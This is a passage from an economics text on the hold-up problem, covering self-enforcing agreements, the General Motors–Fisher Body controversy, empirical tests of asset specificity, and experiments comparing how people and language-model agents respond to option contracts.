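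9 + 8.1 + 7.29 + … = (0.9 × 10) / (1 − 0.9) = 90.

The parts maker will therefore not cheat to gain 60 but will cheat to gain 120. In general, it keeps its word if the gain from cheating, *G*, is no more than *δS*/(1 − *δ*), where *S* is the surplus per period and *δ* is the discount factor.

The result depends on how long the firms expect to trade. If there is a 20% chance in every period that some outside event will end the relationship, the effective discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.72. Future trade is then worth only about 26, so the parts maker would cheat for a gain of 60. When the government announces a ban on petrol car sales, the understanding between the pump firms may therefore weaken years before engine production ends.

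The calculation also assumes that the car maker would leave after being cheated. But it might still need pumps and have no other supplier ready to make them. If the parts maker expects to be forgiven, it has much less to lose by cheating. The threat to leave is more believable if the car maker keeps a second supplier in reserve, even though that supplier costs more.

Benjamin Klein makes the same comparison in his account of hold-up. His "self-enforcing range" is the set of conditions in which neither firm gains enough from a hold-up to outweigh the private sanctions against it. Suppose the pump contract fixes the price, and each percentage point by which copper rises above its expected price adds 3 to what the parts maker could gain by refusing to deliver on the old terms. If the sanctions would mean a loss of 90, the parts maker's limit is a 30% rise. It would still deliver after a 20%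 rise, when the gain from refusing is 60, but not after a 40% rise, when the gain is 120.

When copper falls, the car maker is tempted to demand a lower price for its pumps. Suppose it also gains 3 for each percentage point but earns a surplus of only 5 per period, so its future dealings are worth 45. It keeps its word until copper has fallen by 15%, so the self-enforcing range runs from a fall of 15% to a rise of 30%.

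An ordinary contract term can widen this range. If the firms agree to pass half of any change in the copper price into the price of pumps, each percentage point of change adds only 1.5 to the gain from cheating, and the range runs from a fall of 30% to a rise of 60%. The firms can also move the range by dividing their surplus differently. If they had kept the fixed price but set it lower, so that each earned 7.5 per period, each would have kept its word unless copper moved more than 22.5% in the direction that tempted it to cheat. The lower price would be better if they thought copper was as likely to fall as to rise.

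A firm that cheats may also lose business with others who hear about it. Williamson doubts that reputation alone is enough, because if it were, firms would rely on it for everything. Outsiders may struggle to tell who was at fault. If a tractor company complains that the parts maker held it up, the parts maker can answer that the tractor company changed its order first.

### Written principles for the gaps

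Firms that value their relationship can still quarrel over what fairness requires. As a remedy, David Frydlinger, a Swedish lawyer, and Oliver Hart suggest in *Overcoming Contractual Incompleteness* (2019) that the parties write down principles, such as honesty, loyalty, equity and reciprocity, to guide them when the contract has no answer. The parties discuss what these principles mean for their deal and later use them to decide how to handle gaps.

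The argument builds on Hart's idea of the contract as a reference point. Where the contract has a gap, a side that gets less than it thinks fair may retaliate by cooperating less. Suppose an unforeseen change is worth $10 to the two pump firms together, and each honestly thinks it deserves $7. Their claims total $14, which is $4 more than the gain. If every dollar of disappointment leads to 50 cents of damage through grudging cooperation, the firms lose $2. If an agreed principle had brought each claim down to $5.50, the claims would exceed the gain by only $1, and the damage would be 50 cents.

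This may also help with the problem that a copper clause creates for aluminium. A principle that the firms will share large cost increases equitably applies to both metals, so neither firm can argue that silence about aluminium was deliberate. They may still disagree about what "equitably" means, so the proposal depends at least as much on their discussion before signing as on the wording they agree on.

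The evidence comes mainly from case studies. In one, Island Health, a public health authority in British Columbia, and a group of hospital doctors wrote a contract of this kind after a period of strained relations. Cases like this show that organisations can use the method, but not how the same parties would have fared with an ordinary contract and an equally long conversation. People who agree to write such principles may also be more willing to cooperate than most.

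Guiding principles give little protection against a partner who signs them without intending to follow them. An opportunist can quote $8 million for $4 million of work and call the price equitable. Principles help firms resolve honest conflict, but the firms still need inspection rights, future business worth keeping or a bond to deal with guile.

### Do formal terms drive out goodwill?

The examples above combine formal terms with a relationship, but some critics expect the two to conflict. If safeguards signal distrust, as Ghoshal and Moran feared, a longer contract could damage the goodwill the relationship depends on. Managers would then have to choose between detailed terms and goodwill, and those with good relationships would write simpler contracts.

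In *Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?* (2002), Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger tested this question using data on companies that bought information services from outside suppliers. Managers with more customised contracts also reported more relational governance, and those with more relational governance had more complex contracts. The combination helped to explain how well the exchanges performed.

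That is evidence against the view that formal terms generally drive out cooperation. It fits the copper example, where an index clause helps the firms keep their word by reducing what they would gain from breaking it. A contract may also help a new relationship survive long enough for trust to develop. But the finding is a correlation. Managers may put more effort into both the contract and the relationship when a deal is important, so the two could rise together even if neither supported the other. The result also concerns typical contracts, so a clause that shows unusual distrust could still do harm.

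### Why a firm cannot keep the market's advantages

If managers can settle disputes that contracts cannot, why doesn't one firm make everything? The car maker could buy its suppliers one after another, let each manager keep his profits, and intervene only when that helped. The combined firm would then never do worse than the separate firms and would sometimes do better, so it could grow without limit.

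Williamson argues that selective intervention, in which an owner intervenes only when doing so helps, is impossible. He examines the promises that the two sides would have to make, none of which is self-enforcing. Grossman and Hart trace the difficulty to the owner's residual control rights, which nobody can limit to helpful uses.

The car maker would have to promise that the pump division could keep its profits, but it now controls the accounts. If the division earns $5 million, head office can charge it an extra $2 million for overheads or lower the internal price of pumps. The manager would have to promise to take good care of machines he no longer owns, although he could raise this year's profits by postponing maintenance. The car maker would also have to promise to intervene only when this produced a net gain overall, and to report and share that gain honestly. It can break both promises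 by misdescribing the circumstances, and the manager cannot appeal to a court because courts generally refuse to hear disputes within a firm, a doctrine called forbearance.

The rule that gives the owner the power to settle disputes therefore also makes its promise not to abuse that power unreliable. A manager who expects head office to take his profits will work less hard to earn them. The firm can pay him a salary instead, which removes his reason to neglect the machines, but it then has to supervise him more closely. Williamson concludes that moving work from the market into a firm always weakens incentives and adds administration.

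Internal politics is another drawback. An independent parts maker that wants more money has to find a customer or cut its costs, but a division can also lobby head office for more in the next budget. Its managers may spend time on this that they could have spent working on pumps. Williamson thinks large firms are more open to such lobbying than small ones.

Giving an outsider the power to settle disputes carries a similar risk. Williamson repeats a story from Diego Gambetta's 1993 study of the Sicilian Mafia, in which a livestock seller expects the butcher to cheat him and knows the butcher expects the same of him. Both pay a percentage to a third man, Peppe, who makes them keep their agreement. Gambetta warns that such protectors "invariably overstay their welcome".

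These arguments explain why governance has limits, but they do not show how large the costs are. Williamson admitted in 2005 that bureaucratisation was still poorly understood. In the component example, the choice between a contract at $105 and in-house production at $106 depends on the assumed $6 of bureaucratic costs. If they were $4, the buyer would make the component itself even in calm conditions. The theory can predict that firms will bring more work in-house as their assets become more specific, but it cannot identify the point at which a particular firm should do so without a way to measure these costs.

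## Does hold-up explain how real firms organise themselves?

Economists have tested the link between specific assets and ownership on thousands of components and contracts, but the example they cite most is a single merger. In 1926, General Motors bought the remaining 40% of Fisher Body, its main supplier of car bodies. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) presented the purchase as a way to escape hold-up. Peter Klein wrote in *Coase and the Myth of Fisher Body* (2006) that five independently written papers had shown in 2000 that nearly every detail of this story was wrong.

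### The deal of 1919

In *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration*, Robert Freeland (2000) used company letters and trial records to explain why General Motors wanted the six brothers who ran Fisher Body, the largest body builder in the American car industry. Only a tenth of the cars built in 1919 had closed bodies, with a fixed roof and windows. General Motors did not know how to make them and feared that Ford was about to put them on cheap cars. General Motors' president tried to hire four of the brothers, but they preferred to stay together in the family business.

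General Motors and Fisher Body compromised in September 1919. General Motors paid $27.6 million for 60% of Fisher Body's shares, and the two companies signed a ten-year supply contract. Brooks and Benjamin Klein describe its main terms.

| Term | Whom it protected |
|---|---|
| General Motors buys substantially all its bodies from Fisher | Fisher, which needed dies that fitted only General Motors cars |
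| The price is Fisher's variable cost plus 17.6%, to cover capital and overheads | General Motors, which could not threaten to buy elsewhere |
| General Motors pays no more than other customers do for similar bodies | General Motors |
| An arbitrator settles disputes over costs | Both |
| General Motors may order elsewhere, or build its own plants, if Fisher cannot meet its needs | General Motors |

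Fisher remained free to sell to other car makers. The contract had no terms on where Fisher should build its plants or who should pay for them.

General Motors owned 60% of Fisher's shares but did not control the company. A trust held the shares for five years and could vote them only if all four trustees agreed, and two trustees came from Fisher's side. General Motors named half the board but only two of the seven members of the committee that ran operations. The trust and the brothers' employment contracts both expired in October 1924, halfway through the supply contract.

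### The original story

Closed bodies rose from 17% of the industry's sales in 1920 to 72% in 1926. Klein, Crawford and Alchian argued that this growth made it profitable for Fisher to exploit the contract, until General Motors found the relationship intolerable. In *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership*, Benjamin Klein (1988) wrote that Fisher did this by using too much labour and too little machinery, and by refusing to put its plants next to those of General Motors. Both practices raised the costs to which Fisher added its 17.6%.

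Some invented figures show why this might have been profitable. Suppose Fisher could make a body by hand for $100 of labour and materials and $5 of capital, or by machine for $80 and $12. The machine would lower the total cost by $13. But because the price depends only on labour and materials, Fisher would receive $117.60 for the handmade body and keep $12.60 after all its costs. It would receive $94.08 for the machine-made body and keep $2.08. Fisher would therefore earn $10.52 more per body by using the more expensive method.

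Klein's main evidence was testimony given in an antitrust case in the early 1950s by Alfred Sloan, who was president of General Motors at the time of the merger. Sloan called the cost-plus contract "burdensome" and said that Fisher had been unwilling to invest in body plants beside General Motors' assembly plants.

### What the archives showed

The claim about plant location was wrong. In *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, Coase (2000) found that Fisher had built nearly all its plants close to General Motors factories. On a longer list that Benjamin Klein later compiled, 12 of the 14 assembly plants Fisher built or bought between 1919 and 1924 were near General Motors plants. Coase concluded that Sloan had been describing an argument over who should pay for the plants, since both companies wanted them close together.

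Nobody has produced documents showing that Fisher used wasteful methods. Brooks adds that the contract required "the most modern, efficient and economical methods" and that the trade press praised Fisher's efficiency. Coase thought the accusation implausible because General Motors kept promoting the Fisher brothers. Three of them sat on its board by 1924, and one became head of Cadillac in 1925.

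If Fisher was not cheating, General Motors must have had other reasons to buy it. Freeland gives four:

- General Motors was expanding fast, and the companies disagreed over where to put new body plants and how to finance them.
- Styling now sold cars, so General Motors wanted to design the body and the chassis together.
- Fisher was also making bodies for rivals such as Chrysler while General Motors was short of them.
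- The brothers or their backers might have sold their shares to somebody hostile.

Freeland also stresses that General Motors was anxious to keep the brothers themselves, who nearly left when their contracts expired in 1924. In *The Fable of Fisher Body*, another of the papers from 2000, Ramon Casadesus-Masanell and Daniel Spulber argue that the merger improved the coordination of production and inventories. They also doubt that Fisher's investments were very specific, because the bodies of the time were wooden frames with a metal skin. Benjamin Klein answers that even these bodies needed far more specialised equipment than the open ones they replaced.

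### The Flint dispute

In 2000, Klein accepted that the contract had worked well until 1924 and instead dated the hold-up to the following two years, when General Motors more than doubled its output. In 1925, General Motors asked Fisher to make Buick bodies in Flint, Michigan, beside the Buick assembly plant. Fisher wanted to keep making them in Detroit and ship them 57 miles. That way it could charge General Motors the cost of shipping and handling plus 17.6%, and avoid paying for a new plant.

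Klein concedes that Fisher had good reason to hesitate before building a plant in Flint. The contract had only four years left, and the plant would have been of little use to anyone but General Motors, which could have held up Fisher when the contract expired in 1929. But he argues that Fisher could have asked for a longer contract, and that it instead used the existing one to impose costs on General Motors until General Motors bought it out.

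Freeland raises three objections, and Klein has a reasonable answer to each. The first is that the companies may have dropped the cost-plus price in 1924, as the historians Alfred Chandler and Stephen Salsbury reported. Klein replies that the documents they cite concern only the brothers' employment. He also cites a May 1926 letter in which Fisher's board told shareholders that the 1919 contract was still in force and had been "exceedingly profitable". The letter does not mention the price formula, so some doubt remains.

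Freeland's second objection is that General Motors could have used its 60% stake to overrule Fisher once the trust expired. Sloan testified, however, that he had to respect the minority shareholders, who might have sued if General Motors had cancelled a contract that favoured them.

The third objection is that the brothers no longer stood to gain from a hold-up, because from 1924 a General Motors share plan provided most of their pay. But they would still have gained, since they owned about 20% of Fisher and, through the plan, only 1.6% of General Motors. If Fisher overcharged General Motors by $1 million, the brothers' stake in Fisher would gain $200,000. General Motors would recover $600,000 through its shares in Fisher, leaving a net loss of $400,000, of which the brothers' share would be $6,400.

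The same arithmetic suggests that the overcharging mattered less to General Motors than Klein's account implies, since the company got back 60 cents of every extra dollar it paid. The waste was a bigger problem, because nobody got back the money spent on needless shipping.

It is also uncertain how wasteful the Detroit plant was. General Motors opened a body plant in Flint in November 1926 and closed the Detroit one the next year, which Klein takes as evidence that Flint was the better location for both companies combined. But Fisher had also been supplying Chrysler from Detroit, and Freeland reports that rival car makers stopped buying from Fisher almost as soon as General Motors owned it. Without those customers, the Detroit plant was less useful than it had been in 1925.

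Klein regards the merger price as Fisher's reward for the hold-up. According to Freeland, General Motors gave $136 million of its own shares for Fisher stock that the market valued at $92.3 million. The Fisher brothers held about half of that stock, so their part of the premium was roughly $22 million. Klein's figure is more than $36 million, but he compares what they received with the value of Fisher's net assets rather than its share price. A premium is weak evidence of hold-up because General Motors also needed the brothers to stay. Sloan vetoed a plan to push down Fisher's share price before the purchase because he feared it would offend them.

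### Klein's third account

Klein (2007), in *The Economic Lessons of Fisher Body-General Motors*, describes a different mechanism, in which Fisher got General Motors to pay for half of the new body plants, contrary to their original understanding. He dates this to 1922, when General Motors wanted bodies made beside its Chevrolet plants. The 17.6% markup on labour and materials was meant to give Fisher a return on its own capital. If Fisher invested $10 million in plants and spent $10 million a year on labour and materials, it would earn $1.76 million a year, or 17.6% of its investment. If General Motors paid for half the plants and the price formula stayed the same, that $1.76 million would be a 35.2% return on Fisher's $5 million, less any rent it paid for the other half.

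Brooks replies that the contract did not require Fisher Body to pay for such plants, so Fisher Body had no such obligation to avoid. Minutes from July 1922 show that Fred Fisher, the eldest brother, proposed building the plants on Chevrolet land and leasing them to Fisher Body, and that those present agreed General Motors should own them. General Motors paid for three of the six plants built by 1924 and Fisher Body paid for the other three, which looks like an ordinary compromise. Brooks was Coase's research assistant on the case, so he is not a neutral judge, but the contract is silent on this point, which supports him.

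Even the contract's legal force is disputed. Organizations and Markets' *GM-Fisher* (2008) quotes an exchange in which Victor Goldberg argues that no court would have enforced the contract, because Fisher had not really promised anything in return. Klein answers that both companies behaved as though it were binding. That is enough for his argument, since a company that believes it must keep buying is as exposed to hold-up as one that is legally required to.

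| Claim | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Fisher built its plants far from General Motors | False, as Klein now accepts |
| Fisher used wasteful, labour-heavy methods | No documents support it |
| The companies disagreed about Flint in 1925 | Agreed by all sides |
| The cost-plus price was still in force in 1925 | Probable but disputed |
| General Motors could have overruled Fisher after 1924 | Disputed, with Sloan's testimony against it |
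| Fisher's conduct in 1922 or 1925 was a hold-up | A matter of interpretation |

Further archival work may not settle the disagreement in the last row. Klein calls the Flint quarrel a hold-up, and Coase called it a normal business dispute. Both descriptions fit a supplier that refuses an expensive request the contract does not cover and hopes to be paid for agreeing. Choosing between them would require knowing what the two companies understood in 1919 about plants that neither had yet thought of.

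The case still fits Williamson's account of adaptation, whether or not anybody behaved badly. The contract left out a decision that became important, the companies disagreed about it, and common ownership settled it within months.

### A hold-up after the merger

The clearest hold-up in the story came eight years after the merger. The brothers had lost their fortunes in the Depression, and in March 1934 they threatened to leave together unless they received options on General Motors shares. Executives at the meeting thought the demand was "almost a 'hold up'", in the words of a letter that Freeland quotes. They nevertheless gave the brothers options on 100,000 shares from the executives' own holdings. Benjamin Klein values the options at about $1.1 million.

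General Motors gave in because its other managers still knew little about making car bodies. Sloan had let the brothers run Fisher separately to keep their goodwill, which also preserved their monopoly on that knowledge. In 1988, Klein had argued that a merger protects a buyer even when the specific asset is knowledge, because a large workforce cannot easily threaten to leave all at once. The six brothers were few enough to make that threat. Klein later accepted that this episode might count as a hold-up, though he thought the conduct of 1925–26 was a better example.

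### How typical was Fisher Body?

Coase doubted that hold-up often led to mergers, though he never denied that it could. On a visit to the United States in 1931–32, he had worked out that a customer could exploit a supplier with specialised equipment, but the business people he asked told him that a contract could deal with the risk, for example by having the customer buy the equipment in the supplier's plant. He also visited A. O. Smith in Milwaukee, which made car frames mainly for General Motors, using equipment largely specific to General Motors cars. Coase later learned that the two companies had worked together harmoniously for decades without merging.

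Klein answered that frames were cheaper to make in very large volumes for several car makers, and that the equipment was less specific to one buyer. Either man could be right about frames. Counting such examples will not show how often specific assets lead to mergers, because each side can pick the ones that support its view. Peter Klein makes a similar point in defence of the theory, saying that it rests on dozens or perhaps hundreds of other studies, not on Fisher Body.

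### Car parts, aircraft parts and coal

Kirk Monteverde and David Teece published one of the first statistical tests in 1982, in *Supplier Switching Costs and Vertical Integration in the Automobile Industry*. They studied 133 components used by General Motors and Ford. A supplier that helps to develop a difficult part learns things that a rival would have to learn again, so they measured specificity with a rating of the engineering effort behind each component. The companies were more likely to make a component themselves if it had taken more effort to develop, and the relationship was statistically significant.

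Scott Masten's *The Organization of Production* (1984) examines 1,887 components of a large aerospace system, recording how complex each was and whether it was specialised, meaning useful only to this buyer. He estimated that the contractor would make a component itself about 92% of the time if it was specialised and complex, about 31% if it was specialised but simple, and about 2% if it was neither. The gap between the first two figures fits the theory well, because a complex component is more likely to need unforeseen changes.

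In 1985 Paul Joskow found that the owners of coal-burning power stations built beside a mine seldom relied on short-term purchases. They either owned the mine or signed contracts that lasted for decades. His 1987 article, *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, examines 277 coal contracts. Companies signed longer contracts when the station stood next to the mine, when it bought larger quantities each year, and when it used coal from regions where alternative suppliers were harder to reach.

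Joskow's results are good evidence that companies take the risk of hold-up seriously, but they also support Coase's argument that a contract can be enough protection. A power station beside a mine is about as specific as an asset can be, and many owners still relied on a contract. Specificity seems to be a more reliable predictor of whether companies will protect themselves than of which protection they will choose.

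### The reviews

Howard Shelanski and Peter Klein reviewed this literature in 1995 and found that most of it agreed with the theory. In a stricter 2004 review, Robert David and Shin-Kap Han collected 308 statistical tests from 63 articles and found that 47% gave the theory significant support. Support was above average for asset specificity and below average for uncertainty.

Roughly 145 of the 308 tests, or 47%, were significant in the predicted direction. If the theory had no predictive power, only about 8 would have been significant in that direction by chance at the usual 5% threshold, so the success rate is less damaging than it sounds. The true record is probably somewhat weaker, because journals prefer to publish positive results. In their 2007 survey of the evidence, Francine Lafontaine and Margaret Slade also judged the link between specificity and ownership to be well supported.

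Richard Carter and Geoffrey Hodgson were more critical in 2006, when they re-examined some of the most influential tests and argued that many of the results fit rival theories equally well. A car maker may make its most difficult parts because it knows more about them than any supplier does. In that case, engineering effort would predict ownership even if every supplier were honest.

### What the correlations leave out

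Most of these studies record how specific an asset was and who owned it, but not whether anyone behaved opportunistically or expected to suffer from it. A researcher compiling a data set would enter the 1926 merger as General Motors buying Fisher Body, a supplier with specialised dies, and would count it in favour of the hold-up theory. It would count the same way if General Motors had wanted only to coordinate designs, keep the Fisher brothers or deprive Chrysler of bodies. Historians still cannot agree on which motive mattered most, even with board minutes, private letters and sworn testimony that a table of 1,887 components does not contain.

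The costs that a merger avoids are equally hard to see, because nobody observes what would have happened without it. Companies bring their most troublesome work in-house, so comparing the costs of that work with the costs of buying other parts is misleading. Suppose buying a simple part causes $2 of disputes and delay per unit, while making a complex part in-house causes $6 of bureaucracy. If buying the complex part would have caused $15 of disputes, the company saved $9 per unit by making it. A researcher who compared only the $6 with the $2 would miss that saving and might conclude that making parts in-house is wasteful.

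Fear of hold-up may also lead a supplier to choose general-purpose machines, and the data will then show an ordinary purchase of an unspecialised part. Klein pointed out against Coase in 1988 that nobody sees the specific investments people decided not to make. If disputes are rare, the harm from hold-up could therefore still be large, or it could be small because contracts work as well as Coase believed.

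A better test would look for a change that made hold-up easier or harder without altering the technology, such as a reform that let courts enforce supply contracts more quickly. If hold-up drives mergers, companies with specific assets should have less reason to buy their suppliers after such a reform, while companies that merge to share knowledge should have as much reason as before. The study of highway contracts put a dollar value on adaptation, but its figure combines honest renegotiation with opportunism, and separating them would require knowing what each side knew when it made its demands.

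## Do people and AI agents behave as the hold-up model predicts?

Records of real mergers do not show what each side knew and could gain, but in a laboratory the experimenter sets both. In *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?*, Hoppe and Schmitz (2011) tested several contracts in an experiment with 960 participants. In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents built on large language models play a game with the same structure. The people and the AI agents behaved similarly under one kind of contract and very differently under another.

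### The game

A seller has one unit to offer to one buyer, whom she will never meet again. Before the sale, she can adapt the unit to his needs at a cost of 8 (euros in the experiment). The unit is worth 10 to him without the adaptation, 22 with it, and nothing to anybody else. Adapting adds 12 of value at a cost of 8, so the pair gain 4. The buyer can see whether she adapted the unit, but no court can verify it.

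This is a hard case for contracts because the seller pays for an improvement that only the buyer enjoys. In theory, some ordinary contracts protect an investment that benefits the investor, even if the parties can renegotiate. But when the investment benefits the other party, a renegotiable contract may work no better than having no contract.

Game theorists solve such a game backwards. They first work out what a party that cares only about its own money would do at the last move, and then what the other party, expecting that, would do just before.

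With **no contract**, the buyer names a price after seeing the unit, and the seller accepts or refuses. If she has adapted the unit, she has already spent the 8, so she would accept an offer of 1 and end up at −7 rather than refuse and end up at −8. The buyer would offer just as little for an unadapted unit, so she doesn't adapt it, because adapting wouldn't raise the price.

Under a fixed-price contract, the sale takes place automatically at 15. The seller receives 15 whether or not she adapts, so she doesn't adapt and saves the cost of 8. The buyer would then pay 15 for a unit worth 10, so he refuses to sign.

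**Option.** The buyer may buy at 15 after seeing what the seller did. If he declines, no later sale is possible. He will pay 15 for a unit worth 22 but not for one worth 10, so the seller adapts to win the sale and earns 15 − 8 = 7.

Under a renegotiable option, the buyer may buy at 15, or decline and then offer his own price. Buying an adapted unit at 15 would gain him 7, while declining and offering 1 would gain him 21, so he declines. The seller, who has already paid for the work, accepts 1. A seller who foresees this does not adapt, so the contract achieves nothing.

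Yao and colleagues took the human results from the experimenters' manuscript. The rates include every pair, even those in which someone refused to take part or sign.

| Contract | Does theory predict investment? | Pairs in which the seller adapted |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 22 of 53 (41.5%) |
| Fixed price | No | 15 of 64 (23.4%) |
| Option | Yes | 50 of 55 (90.9%) |
| Renegotiable option | No | 43 of 64 (67.2%) |

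### Why did people invest?

Fairness can explain why some sellers adapted without a contract. Suppose a fair buyer splits the gain equally after subtracting the seller's cost. He pays 15 for an adapted unit, which leaves each side with 7, and 5 for an unadapted one, which leaves each with 5. A seller who is sure of meeting such a buyer should adapt. But if the other buyers pay next to nothing for either unit, a seller earns more on average by adapting only when more than 80% of buyers are fair, so it is not surprising that most sellers did not adapt.

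Under the fixed-price contract, the buyer has to trust the seller, because he signs before he knows what she will do and she gets 15 either way. Fewer than a quarter of the pairs ended up with an adapted unit, a lower rate than with no contract.

The renegotiable option raised investment by about 26 percentage points over no contract, which is harder to explain. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were so few pairs, and a 95% interval calculated from the counts runs from about 8 to 43 points. Kindness alone cannot explain the increase, because the buyer is as free to set the price as he would be without a contract. In either case he could be generous and pay 15 or be greedy and pay 1. Hoppe and Schmitz argue that the standard models of social preferences, in which people care about each other's payoffs as well as their own, therefore predict the same investment with the option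 as with no contract. They suggest that the contract changed what people thought they were owed.

### Contracts as reference points

The idea of a contract as a reference point, familiar from the copper clause, comes from a 2008 theory by Oliver Hart and John Moore. In their account, people who sign a contract do not feel entitled to anything outside its terms, but they may feel entitled to the best outcome within them. Hart and Moore call the grudging work of people who get less than that "shading". A rigid contract reduces the risk of shading because it gives people little to feel cheated about, but it cannot adjust to events as a flexible one can.

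Under the theory, a renegotiable option might protect a seller. If she has signed a contract that mentions 15 and the buyer then offers her 1, she may refuse out of anger. Refusing costs her 1 and him 21. A buyer who expects that reaction, or who feels that he owes 15, will exercise the option.

*Contracts as Reference Points* (Fehr, Hart and Zehnder, 2011) tested the theory on 328 students in Zurich. Each buyer chose between a rigid contract with a single price and a flexible contract that let him pick the price later from a range. Two sellers then competed for the contract in an auction, which set the price in a rigid contract and the lowest permitted price in a flexible one.

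The good usually cost the seller 20 to make, but one time in five it cost 80. At the higher cost, the rigid price was too low for trade, and each side received 10. Under a flexible contract they could still trade, at a price of at least 95. Finally, the seller chose the quality. Normal quality was worth 140 to the buyer and low quality 100. Low quality cost the seller 5 more, so a seller interested only in money would not choose it.

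Buyers chose the rigid contract half the time and earned more from it, an average of 77.9 compared with 68.9 from the flexible one. If everybody cared only about money, buyers would always choose the flexible contract, because they would expect to earn 93 from it and 86 from the rigid one. When costs were low, buyers paid an average of 40.7 under rigid contracts and 51.1 under flexible ones. Sellers delivered normal quality in 94% of the rigid contracts but only 75% of the flexible ones, even though the flexible ones paid them more. This is hard to explain by a simple dislike of unequal payoffs.

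In another version, the experimenters capped the flexible price at 95, which left only one possible price when costs were high. The average payment in those cases fell from 98.4 to 95, but the share with normal quality rose from 70% to 95%. Sellers apparently minded a low price less when the contract allowed no higher one.

Fehr and colleagues also replaced the auction with a random draw from earlier auction prices. The rate of normal quality under rigid contracts then fell from 94% to 84%. They conclude that competition makes a contract's terms seem legitimate, and that without it contracts no longer serve as reference points.

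That conclusion weakens the reference-point explanation of the renegotiable option, because the experimenters, rather than an auction, set the price of 15 in that experiment. People may instead have honoured the contract price because it was an equal split, leaving each side with exactly 7 if the seller adapts.

Signing may also have worked as a promise. Yao and colleagues summarise two experimental papers on hold-up that Tore Ellingsen and Magnus Johannesson published in 2004. In one, Ellingsen and Johannesson found that promises and threats both reduce hold-up, and that fairness makes promises more credible than threats. In the other, they found that parties who cannot communicate invest little and coordinate poorly, although those who do coordinate mostly reach fair outcomes. An option at 15 gives a pair a figure to coordinate on, even if it doesn't bind the buyer.

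These explanations are hard to separate, but further experiments support the view that the contract itself matters. *Reference Points in Renegotiations* (Bartling and Schmidt, 2012) compared renegotiation with and without an initial contract, holding constant what each side would get if the talks failed, and reported that the contract had a highly significant effect. *How Do Informal Agreements and Renegotiation Shape Contractual Reference Points?*, a follow-up to the Zurich study, found that adding informal understandings reduced the trade-off between rigid and flexible terms but did not remove it.

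Erlei and Reinhold (2012), in *To Choose or Not to Choose*, repeated the Zurich experiment and added a version that assigned contract types to the buyers. They found reference-point effects in both versions, but the pattern of shading differed substantially from the original. The benefit of the renegotiable option has less independent support. Schmitz and Hoppe, in *Can Contracts Solve the Hold-Up Problem?*, an earlier working paper with 490 participants, reported the same benefit from option contracts, but that paper belongs to the same project. A repetition by another team, with a price that did not split the gain equally, would help show how large the effect is and where it comes from.

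### The same game between AI agents

Yao and colleagues had two AI models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, act as sales and procurement agents for named firms. They gave each agent the full rules and told it to maximise its firm's profit. The 96 scenarios included the sale of a water treatment unit that the seller could adapt to fittings in an aquarium's tank walls. Half the scenarios used the original amounts, in thousands of dollars, and the other half used triple those amounts. Opus sold to Sol, Sol sold to Opus, and Sol sold to another copy of itself.

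The experimenters added a fifth arrangement to the four above to test whether naming a price would be enough to change behaviour. It had no contract, but the rules mentioned $15,000 as a commonly quoted, non-binding price. In total, the agents played 1,440 games.

Sellers adapted in all 288 games with the plain option. They adapted in none of the 864 games with the quoted price, the renegotiable option or no contract. Under the fixed price, every buyer refused to sign. In one game with the renegotiable option, the seller predicted that the buyer would decline the option and offer about zero whether or not the seller adapted, and concluded, "Adapting would cost 8 with no revenue gain, so I don't adapt."

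Because no seller adapted under the renegotiable option, the games could not show whether this pessimism was justified. The experimenters therefore presented buyers with a unit that had already been adapted, either with no contract or with the renegotiable option. No buyer exercised the option, and none offered more than $1,000 for a unit worth $22,000, or $66,000 in the tripled scenarios. A seller that had trusted these buyers would have lost nearly the whole cost of the work.

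### Obedience and memory

To test whether the agents were greedy only because their instructions told them to maximise profit, the experimenters ran another 1,152 games, half of them without that instruction. They also stopped asking sellers to estimate their revenue before deciding, since the question could have prompted the calculation. As before, every seller adapted under the plain option, and none did under the renegotiable option or without a contract.

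This test is weaker than it sounds, because a model given the job of sales agent and a list of payoffs in dollars has little to pursue besides those payoffs. One of the two wordings of the rules also still described them as profit. The result shows that the explicit order was unnecessary, but not what the models would do in a role that gave them other aims.

A more serious worry is that the models remembered the answer. Hold-up is a textbook problem, and their training data probably included the standard solutions. A model could play the original game correctly by recalling that an option protects an investment. The experimenters therefore changed the numbers so that adapting would be a mistake even with an option. In one game, adapting cost 8 and raised the unit's value from 14 to 42, and the option price was 10. The buyer would pay 10 even for the unadapted unit, so adapting would only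 cut the seller's profit from 10 to 2. All 48 sellers in games of this type declined to adapt.

In the opposite type of game, adapting would win the sale but at a loss. Adapting might cost 30, for example, when the option price was only 21. Neither side gains from such a contract, and in most games at least one side refused to sign. Only 9 of the 48 games reached the seller's decision, and the seller adapted in none of them. Opus was the seller in all 9, so this part of the test has no data for Sol.

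The results with changed numbers are good evidence against the simplest kind of memorised rule, but weaker evidence about ordinary business, because the prompts still listed every payoff and every permitted move. A real sales agent would not be given the payoffs, and might have to work out from months of correspondence that the buyer could walk away from the option.

Smaller models played less well even when they were shown the payoffs. In a separate game, an AI buyer chose how much to invest, and then either the buyer or an automated seller set the price. Opus and Sol made the most profitable choice in all 768 of their decisions, investing when they could set the price and spending nothing when the seller could. Two smaller models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, also spent almost nothing when the seller set the price, but they did badly when they set it themselves. With only the basic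 rules, Luna gave up an average of $88,900 of a possible $137,000, mostly by offering far more than the lowest price the seller would have accepted.

### Which contract terms would still work?

The people in the laboratory played for their own money, while the models acted for a firm, so the gap between 67.2% and zero may not be due only to the difference between people and machines. A human procurement manager told to maximise her employer's profit might also offer 1 for the adapted unit. Giving people the same instructions as the models would show how much of the gap comes from the role.

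The unanimous results are also weaker evidence than they look. The 96 scenarios are the same game with different stories, so 288 identical choices are far from 288 independent pieces of evidence. The models come from only two companies, and Sol took part in every game between two agents. The study is an October 2026 preprint with no journal or conference listed. Its results do point in the same direction as a 2025 study by Samuel Kirshner and co-authors, which it cites. In that study, language models playing the employer chose enforceable incentive contracts where people often relied on a promised bonus.

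If the pattern holds, firms should be careful about terms that work mainly through a sense of fairness. A renegotiable option is one example, and the written principles of loyalty and equity that Frydlinger and Hart recommend may be another. Such terms help partly because people feel bound by them or expect anger if they ignore them. AI agents that look only at the payoffs may ignore them. The plain option protected the investment in both experiments because it changed what the buyer could gain.

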